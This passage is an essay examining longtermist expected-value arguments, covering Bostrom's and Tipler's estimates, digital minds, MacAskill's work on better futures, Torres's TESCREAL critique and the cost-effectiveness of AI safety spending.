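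Tipler's older Omega Point theory makes the problem worse because it predicts infinite computation, and few people could say its probability is exactly zero. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite payoff gives an infinite expected value, so the Omega Point would outweigh Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives. Anyone who declines to base decisions on Tipler's theory already accepts some limit on this kind of reasoning.

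A limit for ignoring small probabilities is hard to set. If people ignore every chance below one in a billion, they have to treat a chance just above that limit completely differently from one just below it. Whether a chance falls below the limit also depends on how they group their actions. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety has one chance in a trillion of preventing a catastrophe, while a billion dollars has one chance in 100,000. A donor who follows this rule would keep the $100, but a government with the same rule might spend the billion.

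Greaves and MacAskill included the lower estimates because they sympathised with the worry. On their figures, a $250 billion pandemic programme has about one chance in two million of preventing extinction, and the proposed asteroid search has about one in 300 billion. A society that ignored chances below one in a billion could still fund work on pandemics and AI, but it would drop the asteroid search, even though that project has the firmest evidence.

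### Doubts about digital minds

Nearly all of the 10⁵⁸ lives in Bostrom's estimate are digital. If no computer can be conscious, as Oppy argued, Bostrom's estimate falls to 10³⁵, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for the Milky Way falls from 10⁴⁵ to 10³⁶. Greaves and MacAskill say that computers can be conscious according to leading theories in the philosophy of mind.

Doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious changes the expected value little, since someone who gives digital consciousness only a 10% chance still expects 10⁵⁷ lives. But this calculation leaves out the harm unconscious computers might do by taking the place of people. If humanity handed the galaxies to machines that felt nothing, it would lose the 10³⁵ biological lives as well.

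A reader commenting on *How big is the cosmic endowment* suggests that digital minds might be practically immortal, easy to copy and without clear boundaries between individuals. It would then be unclear what counts as one "life", and multiplying human lives by a large number may not measure the value of such a future.

### From survival to quality

Bostrom imagined the happiness in each of the 10⁵⁸ lives in his estimate as a teardrop of joy, and added that people must make sure "these truly are tears of joy". William MacAskill centred a 2025 series of essays on this concern, some co-written with Fin Moorhouse. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates "surviving", the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, from "flourishing", how good the future is if people do survive. AI takeover counts as a failure to survive, even if the machines then fill the universe.

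The expected value is the chance of surviving, S, multiplied by the share F of the best achievable value. MacAskill illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%. Making survival certain would add

0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of the best achievable value, while making the future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all risk of extinction.

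F could be so low because a future has to go right in many ways at once. If its value is the product of ten factors, and each is half as good as it could be, the future is worth less than a thousandth of the best possible one. Moravec and Kurzweil treated the spread of intelligence as the achievement itself, but MacAskill thinks that intelligence could fill every galaxy and the future could still lack nearly all the value it might have had.

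The comparison measures the possible gain without accounting for how much of it anyone could achieve. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. His proposals include deciding early who may own space and what rights digital beings have, and preventing a small group from seizing power.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never give a negative result, although the future could easily be worse than nothing. A civilization with room for 10⁵⁸ happy lives could instead hold as many miserable ones. Moravec and Tipler gave little reason to expect that powerful minds would choose the happy lives.

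MacAskill accepts that such futures deserve serious attention. In a note to *Better Futures* (2025), he estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness. A future would then be bad overall if suffering made up more than a fifth of everything its inhabitants feel, using the lower weight, or more than an eleventh, using the higher one. He expects suffering to be less common than missed chances for happiness, so he suspects that making good futures better usually matters more, though he is far from certain. If suffering turns out to be common enough to outweigh happiness, the huge numbers become a reason to fear expansion.

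### Torres on where the sums come from

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism, argues that these calculations carry over the aims of transhumanism. In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper in *First Monday* that grouped longtermism with transhumanism, Extropianism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced the movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics.

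The references and acknowledgements in Bostrom's 2003 paper show a connection with the Extropians. But an argument can be sound whatever its origin, and multiplying ten billion people by ten thousand centuries doesn't require transhumanist beliefs.

Torres's criticism of Bostrom's definition is stronger. Bostrom counts the permanent loss of humanity's "potential" as an existential catastrophe, and he measures that potential mainly by the number of digital people who could live across the galaxies. If a billion people lived happily on Earth for a billion years and never left, there would be 10¹⁶ lives, or one part in 10⁴² of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸. By this measure, their history would be almost as complete a failure as extinction. Most people would call it a great success, which suggests that the calculation depends on a view about what humanity is for.

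### The case for survival without the stars

Much of the argument for preventing extinction still holds if estimates of the future's value exclude settled galaxies and digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper points out that a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting a billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives a century, gives 10¹⁴ expected lives.

One can remove more than that. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that a billion dollars of AI safety work would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the cost of each life saved depends on whom one counts:

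| Lives counted | Number at stake | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| People on Earth, with a 20% risk of extinction every century | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| People on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | $1 |

At $4,000 a life, bed nets are more cost-effective than the first line and less cost-effective than the second. But the first line assumes only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, while the expert estimates that Greaves and MacAskill cite are mostly between 1% and 10%. If the chance were 10% and spending prevented the same share of the risk, saving a person alive today would cost $125. Without the cosmic numbers, the case for this spending depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether money can prevent it, and people can at least investigate both questions.

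*High risk, low reward* lists several other reasons philosophers have given for humanity to survive, which don't depend on the number of future lives: extinction would leave human projects unfinished, end every family, nation and culture, and stop art, science and philosophy. For someone who cares about these things, machine successors with happy lives would replace only part of what humanity lost, however many there were.
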